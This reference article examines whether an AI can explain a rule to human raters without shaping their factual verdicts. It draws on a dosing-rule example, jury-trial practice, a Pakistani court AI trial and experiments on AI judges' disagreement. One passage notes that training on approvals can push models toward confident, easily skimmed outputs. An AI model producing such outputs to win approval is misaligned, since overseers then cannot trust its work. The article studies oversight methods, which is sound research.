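# Separating rule explanation from factual judgment in AI-assisted oversight

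## The parts of a judgment and what it would mean to separate them

People supervise AI systems largely by applying written standards, or criteria, to what the systems produce. The person applying a criterion, called a rater, might read a chatbot's reply and decide whether it is accurate or whether it breaks a particular rule. Content moderators and judges do similar work when they apply a content policy to a post or a statute to a course of events. AI systems now help with this work in two ways. They can explain what a criterion means and requires (rule explanation), or they can help establish what is true of the case (factual judgment). The hope in separating the two is that an AI could teach a rater the rule and leave the verdict to the rater.

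### Why people rate AI outputs, and why they need help

Developers use ratings to train models, test them, and monitor them in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people score or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model toward the outputs people preferred. Some developers now have AI systems do much of the rating. But they still use human judgments to train and evaluate those AI raters, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

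According to Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, raters face longer and more complex outputs with each generation of models, and the mistakes they make under time pressure pass into the next model through training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how checking can get worse with each round of training if a developer counts approvals as successes, because training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

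Developers also cannot simply replace the rater with an automatic test. Many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human verification as necessary for them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, with fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the output is correct.

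The field of scalable oversight deals with this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans, and the name also covers the methods proposed for doing so. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. One method is critique, in which an AI system points out flaws in an output for the rater to consider. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's work with raters, presents critique as a way to help people spot errors they would otherwise miss. Another method is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side is right.

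In critique and debate, the AI discusses the output under review. An AI that only explained the criterion would do less, but whether it would also influence the verdict less depends on what a verdict consists of.

### Five parts of a judgment

Suppose a rater must decide whether a chatbot's reply breaks the rule "do not give individual dosing advice". This rule is invented, but developers have similar ones. The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, instructs models to give users information on medical, legal and financial matters without the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its tools to offer others "tailored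 advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The word "tailored" raises much the same question of interpretation as "individual".

Suppose a father writes that his son weighs 20 kilograms and has a fever, and asks how much paracetamol to give him. The chatbot answers that the usual dose for children is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that a pharmacist can confirm the amount. It does not multiply the dose by the son's weight, which would give 200 to 300 milligrams. The rater's judgment has five parts.

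1. *The rule's text*: the six words "do not give individual dosing advice".
2. *The interpretation*: what those words require. On a narrow reading, advice is individual only if it states an amount for a particular person. On a broad reading, it is enough that someone has described a particular patient and the reply lets him work out the amount.
3. *The facts*: what the father wrote, what the reply contains, and what is true of paracetamol.
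4. *The application*: the step that decides whether the facts meet the criterion as interpreted.
5. *The verdict*: "violates" or "does not violate".

The verdict is *v* = *A*(*i*, *f*), where *i* is the interpretation, *f* is the facts and *A* is the application. Two raters who agree on every fact in the conversation can still reach opposite verdicts, because the reply passes on the narrow reading and fails on the broad one.

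Some of the rater's questions are only about what the rule means, and she could answer them before seeing any conversation. Examples are whether a dose range by body weight counts as individual, and whether sending the user to a pharmacist takes a reply outside the rule. Other questions are about facts, such as whether the father stated a weight, whether the reply used it, and whether 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram is the correct range.

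A rater can use a reference book to check whether the dose is in the correct range, but she has to interpret the rule to know whether that matters. On the most natural reading it doesn't, because a correct individual dose is still individual dosing advice. The interpretation therefore also determines which facts she needs to find. If she checks the figure and passes the reply because the figure is right, she has misread the rule, even though she has made no factual error.

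Some questions involve both the rule and the facts. Suppose the reply had added "for a boy of about that size, most parents use one small spoonful". Raters could all see the same words and accept the broad reading, yet still disagree about whether this amounts to advice for this boy. Lawyers call this a "mixed question of law and fact". *Not Shaken Not Stirred* (2026), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, distinguishes three senses of the term and reports that American federal courts usually mean the application step alone. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), a man had bought a creditor's claim against a bankrupt company for $5,000, and he had a romantic relationship with a woman who sat on the creditor's board and was also an officer of the bankrupt company. The price and the relationship were facts, the test for who counts as an "insider"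 was law, and whether those facts satisfied that test was the mixed question. Mixed questions matter in a legal system that gives questions of law to judges and many questions of fact to juries, because they don't obviously belong to either.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats interpretation and application as a single stage, comparable to what a court does when it decides a case. It quotes a legal commonplace, that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". Its example is the rule "minimize harm", which a model could take to cover only physical harm or to include emotional and reputational harm, switching unpredictably between the two. The paper is surely right about how people and models reason. Raters often discover what they think "individual" means by looking at a reply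 that is nearly individual. The five parts are the things a verdict depends on, and a rater may work through them in any order, or several at once.

Raters need help interpreting rules, and not only badly drafted ones. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers wrote scoring criteria based on workshops with community members. When they applied the criteria themselves, they often drew on what they remembered of the participants' reasons. Annotators who had not attended the workshops lacked that context and sometimes interpreted the criteria differently from what the researchers had meant. Better wording could have settled some of the disagreements, though probably not all. OpenAI has the same problem with its Model Spec, which many people have worked on. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists, among the recurring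 reasons for revising the text, ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour.

### Forms of help, from a paraphrase to a verdict

An AI can supply any of these parts except the rule's text, which somebody has already written. The table ranks six forms of help from least to most intrusive, based on how much of the judgment the AI supplies.

| Form of help | In the dosing case | What the AI supplies | Must the AI see the case? |
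|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the rule | "Do not tell a particular person how much of a medicine to take" | The text in other words | No |
| General examples | Two replies about a different drug, one that breaks the rule and one that does not | Some of the interpretation | No |
| Answer about a borderline type of case | "A range by body weight counts as individual if the user has stated a weight" | The interpretation at the disputed point | No |
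| Pointers to passages in the case | Highlighting on "20 kilograms" and "per kilogram" | A selection of the facts | Yes |
| Reasoning about the case | "The father can work out one amount for his son from this reply" | Facts and application | Yes |
| Verdict | "Violates" | The whole judgment | Yes |

OpenAI's specification relies heavily on general examples, usually a compliant and a non-compliant reply to the same prompt, often chosen to lie near a boundary. In one pair, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The compliant reply gives orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, as the typical explanation, mentions other causes and recommends a doctor if the symptoms are severe or frequent. The violating reply states flatly that the user has orthostatic hypotension. Since both replies name the same condition, a reader can infer that the fault is diagnosing this user with certainty.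 OpenAI could write this guidance about the rule without seeing a new case.

Some tools are harder to classify. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that highlight the relevant policy clauses for a human moderator. Such a tool belongs with the pointers, even though it shows the moderator only policy text, because the model has to read the post to choose the clause. A moderator who sees the harassment clause highlighted learns that the model has flagged the post as possible harassment.

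Jain and colleagues split a fact-checking assistant's output into search results, selected quotations, reasoning, judgments and a confidence score, and gave raters different subsets to find out which were too leading. How the same help is presented also matters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares two ways of showing annotators an AI's suggested labels: as a line of text, or already highlighted on the answer form, where they take less work to accept. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a candidate label but makes them choose one from the full set of options, so that they can't just click "approve".

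The ranking is based on how much the AI contributes, which need not match how much it influences the verdict. Its influence is an empirical question. An answer about ranges by body weight could settle the father's case completely, while highlighting two phrases might not change the rater's view at all.

Researchers have two standard terms for unwanted influence. Anchoring is the pull that a value or answer seen first exerts on a later judgment. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes the worry in AI-assisted labelling as people passively accepting incorrect suggestions, although an anchor can also pull someone toward the right answer. Over-reliance is following AI help when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Jain and colleagues test for it by comparing raters who had the AI's help with raters who did not, on cases where the AI's own verdict was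 wrong.

Neither term fits rule explanation very well. A paraphrase of the dosing rule contains no verdict for the rater to follow or resist. But even a completely accurate paraphrase could, through its emphasis, make the rater more likely to answer "violates".

### Two conditions for separation

Separation can be defined more exactly with two conditions, which are this reference's own and not standard terms in the field.

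The *input condition* is that the AI produced the explanation without seeing the case. An explanation that meets this condition is case-blind. The *effect condition* is that the explanation changes verdicts only by correcting misreadings of the rule. In the notation above, the explanation may move a rater from *A*(*i*, *f*) to *A*(*i′*, *f*) only if *i* was a misreading and *i′* is not. It must not change the facts she finds or how strictly she applies the rule to them. For example, the rater who passed the reply because its figure was correct would be right to change her method, and perhaps her verdict, when she learns that the rule also covers correct doses.

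An organisation can check the input condition from a record of what the AI received, but a case-blind explanation doesn't automatically meet the effect condition. Suppose the AI has seen no conversation and explains the dosing rule with three stories of accidental overdose and no example of an acceptable reply. A rater who already understood the rule may now read the father's exchange with more suspicion, noticing the "20 kilograms" and passing over the pharmacist. Her interpretation of the rule is still correct, but the explanation has changed which facts she notices or lowered her threshold for calling something a violation.

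A case-blind explanation can also settle a point that the rule's author left open. If the AI explains that ranges by body weight always count as individual, it decides the father's case and every other case like it in advance. A rater who had taken the narrow reading then changes her verdict because the AI has chosen the other reading for her, although the rule permitted both.

The rater may also reveal the details of a case to the AI through her own question. If she asks whether a range per kilogram counts as individual when a parent has just given a child's weight, she has told the AI nearly everything that matters in the conversation. The AI's answer is then close to a verdict on the case, even though it has not seen the conversation itself.

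An explanation can also meet the effect condition while breaking the input condition. An AI might read the whole exchange and then write exactly the sentence that a case-blind explanation would have contained, correcting a rater's misreading of the rule and doing nothing else. The same sentence might meet the effect condition for one rater and not for another, because what counts as a correction depends on how each rater understood the rule beforehand.

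The effect condition is hard to apply when a rule has no settled reading, because identifying a misreading requires a correct reading to compare it with. Sometimes whoever wrote the rule can supply one, or the organisation that runs the rating can stipulate one. But if nobody has decided whether a range by body weight counts as individual, there is no misreading to correct yet, and anyone who answers that question while explaining the rule is helping to make it.

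## The view that AI may explain the rules while people find the facts

The simplest way to divide the work is for the AI to explain the rule and the person to do everything else. In the notation *v* = *A*(*i*, *f*), the AI helps with *i* but not with *f* or *A*. The argument for this division is based on some differences between rules and cases, and on long experience with common-law jury trials, which divide judgments in nearly the same way.

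### What a rule has that a case lacks

A rater who misunderstands a rule makes the same mistake every time it matters. Suppose she rates 1,000 replies, and 80 of them give a dose range by body weight to someone who has described a particular patient. If she reads the rule more narrowly than its author meant, she will be too lenient on all 80. If she understands the rule but misreads one conversation in fifty, she will make about 20 mistakes. Some of those won't affect the verdict, and a second rater would probably catch most of the rest. But a second rater who learned the rule from the same bad summary wouldn't catch any of the 80 errors, and a model trained on those ratings would learn that such dose ranges are acceptable.

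Misreadings like this occurred among the annotators who scored images of cultural artifacts. It is an open question how much of raters' error comes from misreading the criteria rather than the cases, and the argument is weaker if the share is small.

A rule is also a single text that applies to many cases. Its author can read one explanation, correct it and give it to every rater, whereas checking the facts takes new work for each of the 1,000 conversations. The author can decide what the rule means, including whether a range counts as individual, but nobody has that authority over facts such as how much paracetamol is safe for a child.

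Mistakes about the rule may also be easier to fix. Suppose the rater records three answers for each reply: whether the user described a particular patient, whether the reply gave a range by weight, and whether it stated an amount. If the author later finds that the explanation was too narrow, the organisation can find every reply marked "yes, yes, no" and change its verdict without anyone rereading a conversation. If the rater had recorded only "does not violate", someone would have to recheck every reply she passed. Someone would also have to reread conversations if the corrected rule depended on a fact she hadn't recorded, such as whether the user was a nurse.

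AI systems are also fairly good at explaining rules, at least in law. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred the AI's answers to common hypothetical cases over a fellow professor's about 75 percent of the time. It also cites an evaluation, which Ho co-wrote, in which leading AI legal-research products hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, so somebody needs to vet the explanations.

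Vetting an explanation once works for a fixed text, but much less well for answers in a chat window. Ho and Martin report research showing that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of words depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. In their own test, they asked a model a question that misstated a court's holding, and the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. Two raters who ask about the same rule in different words could therefore get different versions of it, neither of which the rule's author has approved.

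### The judge gives the law and the jury finds the facts

In a common-law jury trial, the judge tells lay jurors what the law requires, and they decide what happened. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases*, last updated in March 2026, offers model wording to federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. In that wording, the judge tells jurors that "you and only you will be the judges of the facts" and that they must follow the law as given, whether or not they agree with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sparf v. United States* (1895) that jurors in federal criminal trials must take the law from the judge.

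A committee writes this model wording before any particular case exists, leaving blanks for the parties' names and claims. It is about as close as the law comes to a case-blind explanation, and one revision can affect every courtroom that uses it. But the trial judge, who fills in the blanks and chooses which instructions to give, is not case-blind, because she hears the same evidence as the jury. Trial procedure therefore can't rely on the input condition. It instead restricts what she may say, which is meant to secure something like the effect condition.

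The judge tells jurors not to treat anything she says or does, including agreeing to a private conference with the lawyers, as a sign of what she thinks of the evidence. Federal judges may comment on the evidence within limits. In *Quercia v. United States* (1933), a judge told the jury that the defendant had wiped his hands while testifying, and that this was almost always an indication of lying. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the judge had gone beyond commenting on the evidence and had in effect added to it. Some states are stricter. Washington's constitution, for example, forbids judges to comment to juries on matters of fact.

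Such limits make sense if jurors who must defer to the judge about the law tend to defer to her about everything else too. A rater could easily start to defer to an AI in the same way after it has clearly and correctly explained the dosing rule.

Courts also usually bar expert witnesses from telling jurors what the law is. Experts may give opinions about facts, and Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows those opinions to address the issue the jury must decide. But in *Marx & Co. v. Diners' Club* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a trial judge should not have let a securities lawyer testify about the legal obligations a contract created. In an example from the official note to Rule 704, a lawyer may not ask a witness whether a dead man had "capacity to make a will", since the witness may have the wrong legal test in mind. The lawyer may ask whether the man could know what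 he owned and who would naturally inherit it, and could form a rational plan for dividing it. This question includes the legal test, so the witness has to supply only facts about the man's mind.

The parties can challenge the judge's account of the law. Under Rule 51 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she must show them her proposed instructions and let them object on the record before she reads the instructions to the jury. An appeals court can then review the wording afresh, while the Seventh Amendment protects a civil jury's findings of fact from most re-examination.

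### Who applies the law to the facts

Someone still has to answer the mixed question of law and fact, and in an ordinary trial the jury usually does. In a negligent driving case, for example, jurors return a general verdict, such as "for the plaintiff", after deciding both how the defendant drove and whether that was negligent.

In criminal cases, the U.S. Constitution protects the jury's role in applying legal standards to facts. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the government charged a man with making false statements on federal loan documents. The jury could convict him only if the statements were "material", roughly meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. The trial judge told the jury that the statements were material, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that the jury should have decided this.

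In a special verdict, the jury finds the facts and the judge applies the law to them. Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge ask the jury written questions of fact, such as whether the driver had stopped at the light. In practice, the form often includes questions like "was the defendant negligent?", which require the jury to apply the law as well as find the facts.

| Arrangement | Interpretation | Facts | Application |
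|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | Judge | Jury | Jury |
| Special verdict, on purely factual questions | Judge | Jury | Judge |
| AI explains the rule, rater judges | AI, ideally from a text the author has approved | Rater | Rater |

The AI arrangement therefore resembles the general verdict and shares its main weakness. If a judge misstates the law and the jury returns only "for the plaintiff", an appeals court can't tell which facts the jury found. Unless the error was harmless, the court will usually have to order a new trial, which reopens the facts. With a special verdict, the court can sometimes apply the correct law to the answers the jury has already given. So the claim that an organisation can correct a rule without reopening the facts applies mainly to raters who record their findings, as juries do in special verdicts.

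Rule 49 also allows a compromise in which the jury returns a general verdict and answers written questions. If the answers contradict the verdict, the judge can send the jury back to reconsider. A rater could likewise give both a verdict and factual answers. If she recorded that the father had described a particular child and that the reply let him work out a dose, but then marked "does not violate" under the broad reading, the mismatch would show that she had not understood the explanation.

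Breaking a judgment into questions also has risks. In *United States v. Spock* (1969), a prosecution for conspiring to help men resist the draft, the judge gave the jury ten yes-or-no questions along with the general verdict. A federal appeals court overturned the convictions, partly because leading jurors through a case one step at a time can push them towards "guilty". An AI that turned the dosing rule into a checklist might push a rater towards "violates" in a similar way.

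### Why jurors may not ask a chatbot

Jurors need the law explained, but courts forbid them to ask a chatbot what "negligence" means, even if chatbots explain law reasonably well. In the Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for civil trials in the western United States, the judge tells jurors not to research the case or the law because they will receive all the legal instruction they may properly consider. The copy of California's criminal instruction in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* also forbids jurors to investigate "the facts or the law". The Third Circuit wording rules out dictionaries, internet searches and "any other electronic tools" without naming AI, and the committee asks judges to update the examples as technology changes.

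The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) warns that a juror who asks a chatbot about the standard for negligence gets a confident answer with citations, but the answer may ignore which state's law governs the case and may include invented statutes. The article objects that this is instruction from "a source no judge authorized and no attorney can cross-examine". Even a fully accurate answer would come from a source with no authority to give it, and neither side could object because neither would know about it. The Ninth Circuit's *Consideration of Evidence* bans outside research for a similar reason, so that each party has a chance to address the evidence on which the jury decides.

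Jurors who don't understand the law can send the judge a note. In *Rogers v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a judge should answer such a note in open court, after giving the defendant's lawyer a chance to be heard. If a juror secretly consults a chatbot instead, the court has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what answer it gave and whether the answer affected the verdict. According to the National Law Review article, there were no known reports as of June 2026 of a civil verdict being overturned for this reason, but such misconduct had probably gone undetected.

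The ban also covers dictionaries, so it is not really an objection to machines. A rating organisation could meet both concerns behind the ban by having the rule's author approve the AI's explanations and by logging what each rater asked and was told. But a trial has two opposing parties with a strong interest in catching a slanted instruction, while nobody in the dosing case represents the father or the developer whose chatbot answered him. The organisation would therefore have to give someone the job of reading the log and challenging the explanations.

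### What American judges use AI for

Unlike jurors, judges have to work out what the law means as part of their job. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

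Of the 110 judges who answered a question about specific uses, 30.0 percent used AI for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Whether the responses suggest a preference for help with law over help with facts depends on how the uses are grouped. When Jaitley and colleagues combined document review with summarising, analysing text and preparing case timelines, the figure was 31.8 percent, two judges more than for legal research.

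Only five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions", and two to "make decisions". These are self-reports from the 22 percent of judges who replied, and some may have been reluctant to admit using AI on the merits of a case. The survey also can't show how research done with AI affected judges' views of the evidence. One judge used AI "like a treatise" before starting legal research, which is close to the division of labour this view recommends, but another listed "fact research" as a use.

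### The JudgeGPT trial

A field experiment in Pakistan shows in more detail what judges ask an AI. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for the country's trial courts. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and searched about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for passages relevant to each question. Its answers cited those passages in footnotes that the judge could open.

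The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in judicial work.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

The specific course greatly increased use. Judges who took it sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without access, while judges with access who took only the general course sent about 25 more.

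In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law, procedure or a legal concept. For example, one judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a new family suit. In about a fifth of prompts, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with a task such as correcting the grammar of an order. In another fifth, judges left more of the judging to JudgeGPT, asking it to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an opinion without much guidance. For example, one judge asked whether the accused was entitled to bail in a smuggling case after an investigating officer had inserted his name.

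So judges mostly asked for rule explanation when they were free to ask for anything, but they also made other kinds of requests. The categories don't reflect JudgeGPT's replies, because the researchers classified the chats using a language model that saw only what the judges had typed. If a judge asked an abstract question about bail and the answer discussed the kind of evidence in her case, the chat would still count as seeking information.

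The specific course also moved judges away from using the tool to explain rules. Judges who took it devoted a smaller share of their use to open-ended legal questions, and a larger share to improving and summarising text, than judges who had access and took the general course. The specific course had warned them that the tool was especially likely to hallucinate on open-ended legal questions. This is a problem for the view that AI should explain the rules, because the people who built the tool considered unrestricted rule explanation one of its riskier uses.

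Mehmood and colleagues' main finding is that districts resolved more cases when a larger share of their judges had been assigned to JudgeGPT and the specific course in March 2024. In the median district, where this share was about 20 percent, the estimated effect was 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200.

This estimate does not come from comparing the three groups, because the two smaller groups began their courses in February 2025, after the court records used in the analysis end. A district's share also depends on how many of its judges signed up, which was not randomised, although the researchers found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts beforehand. The exposure variable is a share of a district's judges, so it can't exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics give it a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. If those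 values went into the analysis, a few extreme districts could account for much of the estimate. An alternative analysis using the logarithm of the number of trained judges also found an increase, so the result may well hold, but the 6.3 percent figure deserves some caution.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about rule explanation, because the trained judges got help with editing, summarising and drafting as well as with the law, and any of these could have saved them time.

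The researchers found no sign that faster work reduced quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent for a 20-point rise in the share of trained judges, though the statistical evidence for any fall was weak. To assess writing, they had a language model compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific course, compared with 42 percent for judges without access, but the evidence for this difference was also statistically weak. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73.0 percent of the time. The researchers detected no change in the opinions' length or readability.

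None of these outcomes measures how judges decided. The paper does not report effects on which side won, how often judges granted bail or convicted, or what facts they found. The researchers scored opinions for biased language about women and religion and found no clear change, but a judge can believe a different witness without changing her tone. Reversals on appeal are an indirect check at best, and the researchers expect it may take several years before they can count them.

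The JudgeGPT trial cannot show that judges kept the AI's explanation of the law separate from their own judgment of the facts. Pakistani trial judges both interpret the law and hear the witnesses, so a judge who asks JudgeGPT about bail law then weighs the evidence herself with the answer still in mind. Even if the answers had made judges more willing to believe the police, cases could still have closed faster, with no more appeals and slightly better writing.

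## The view that interpreting a rule already decides cases

An AI can explain the rules while people find the facts only if someone can settle the interpretation *i* before anyone looks at the facts *f*. Legal thinkers have long given reasons to doubt that this is possible, and so has some recent research on AI evaluation. The strong form of the objection is that an AI that tells a rater what "individual" means has already told her how to mark the father's conversation, only earlier and less visibly than an AI that tells her "violates".

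### Words with unsettled edges

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane is one. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, since otherwise people couldn't use it to communicate. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra. They share some features with the standard case and lack others. Nobody can deduce from the rule whether it covers them, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general language "open texture".

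Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI models with judges, quotes Hart on two handicaps that he thought every rule-maker has, ignorance of future facts and unsettled aims. The person who wrote the dosing rule may have both. He may never have imagined a reply that gives a range per kilogram to a parent who has mentioned a weight. He may also never have decided whether he wanted to prevent overdoses or to stop the chatbot from acting as a clinician, because no earlier case forced him to choose. A correct range with a referral to a pharmacist looks harmless under the first aim but looks like a violation under the second. If someone asks him which he meant, he may have to decide then.

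The father's conversation is a borderline case under the rule, so whoever chooses between the narrow and broad readings also decides the verdict. The rater can still check the dose and reread the messages, but what she finds is unlikely to change that verdict.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008) recounts his counterexample in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to apply the rule to a monument. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. If he was right, an AI that explained only the words of a rule would never explain enough to settle a case, and an AI that also explained the rule's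 purpose would be deciding still more of the case.

The truck example shows that a word's core has exceptions, and that people notice them by thinking about what the rule is for. It doesn't show that a park keeper has to think about purposes before turning away an ordinary delivery truck.

### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

A US judge has given an unusually candid account of asking an AI about a word of this kind. In the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), an insurer had refused to defend a landscaper, James Snell, against a lawsuit over an injury on a trampoline he had sunk into the ground. The parties disagreed about whether installing it was "landscaping", which the policy did not define. The court ruled against Snell without deciding that question, because he had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground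 equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the ruling but wrote a separate opinion about the hours he had spent on the word.

Newsom started with dictionaries, which left him unsure whether landscaping had to be natural and whether it had to be done for looks. He then studied photographs of the trampoline. It didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he disliked deciding on instinct. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word means altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it can be. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a more equivocal answer to that second question.

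Newsom wrote that asking the second question might have been a mistake. His worry fits the separation between rule explanation and judgment, since his first question was only about the word, while his second was about applying it. But the first answer had already addressed both points that troubled him, by including practical purposes and things that nobody plants. A judge who accepts both has few grounds left for excluding a trampoline. ChatGPT gave that answer before the trampoline was mentioned, so its explanation was case-blind and still came close to deciding the case. The trial court had used dictionaries and reached the opposite conclusion.

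Newsom took the answers seriously mainly because language models train on enormous amounts of everyday writing, so they may be good evidence of how ordinary people use words. He proposed the models as one tool among several. Scholars have since argued about whether anyone could tell if such a tool was right. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Jonathan Choi finds that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to how the prompt is worded, how researchers process the output and which model they use. This agrees with the research on prompt phrasing that Ho and Martin reported.

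In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) quote both objections and answer them with an experiment. They took real contracts, removed a negotiated term, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict the missing term from the rest of the contract. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent, and the models also did well on more than 100 further contracts. They were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

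This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's reading of a legal text can never be graded. But Arbel and Hoffman could grade the answers only because the parties had written a term. In Hart's penumbra there may be no hidden term to recover, because whoever wrote the dosing rule never addressed ranges per kilogram or even formed a view on them. An AI could predict what most authors would have wanted, which might be a sensible way to fill the gap, but it would still be filling a gap rather than recovering a term. Its predictions would also suit authors with unusual aims least.

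### What interpretive guidance did to models' verdicts

Experiments with AI judges can show how much a method of interpretation matters, because researchers can keep the rule and the case fixed and change only the method. A study by He and colleagues did this with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The judges were five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all released in 2024 or 2025 and now well behind the best models. Each read a real exchange between a user and a chatbot and judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule.

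To measure disagreement, the researchers used entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y* on a scenario *s*, the disagreement on that scenario is

*D*(*s*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

With five judges and two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers then averaged *D* over all the scenarios.

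When the models had no guidance, at least one dissented in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the 56 rules. The share was 94 percent for a rule that replies must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

The researchers then used 5,000 scenarios to test the five rules with the most disagreement. Each model judged every scenario once without guidance and once under each of 12 interpretive strategies, most of them adapted from the canons that lawyers use to read statutes. For instance, a model had to follow the ordinary meaning of the words under the "narrow" strategy and the rule's purpose under the "broad" one. The table gives the average entropy without guidance and under the strategies that left the least and the most disagreement.

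| What the reply must do | No guidance | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

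The best strategy reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. This figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the best strategy differed from rule to rule and was selected for the table after the results were known. Some strategies also created disagreement in scenarios where the models had previously agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 strategies removed more disagreement than it created, which was to assume that every word in the rule adds something.

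In a second experiment, He and colleagues rewrote the rules instead. They had one model judge each scenario under all 12 strategies, as if it were 12 interpreters, and chose the five rules on which those interpreters disagreed most. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers prompted it for batches of revisions and kept whichever gave the least disagreement. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement and penalizing departures from the original text. The best revisions reduced average entropy on the 5,000 scenarios from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

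One of the original rules required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision required only that they "not promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 because the original left more room for disagreement about unrelated replies, such as a pancake recipe. An interpreter who takes the original literally has to mark the recipe as a violation because it does nothing to oppose torture, while one who considers the rule's purpose lets it pass. Under the revision, both let it pass. But the revision is also weaker, since a neutral description of slavery now complies. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had not changed substantially.

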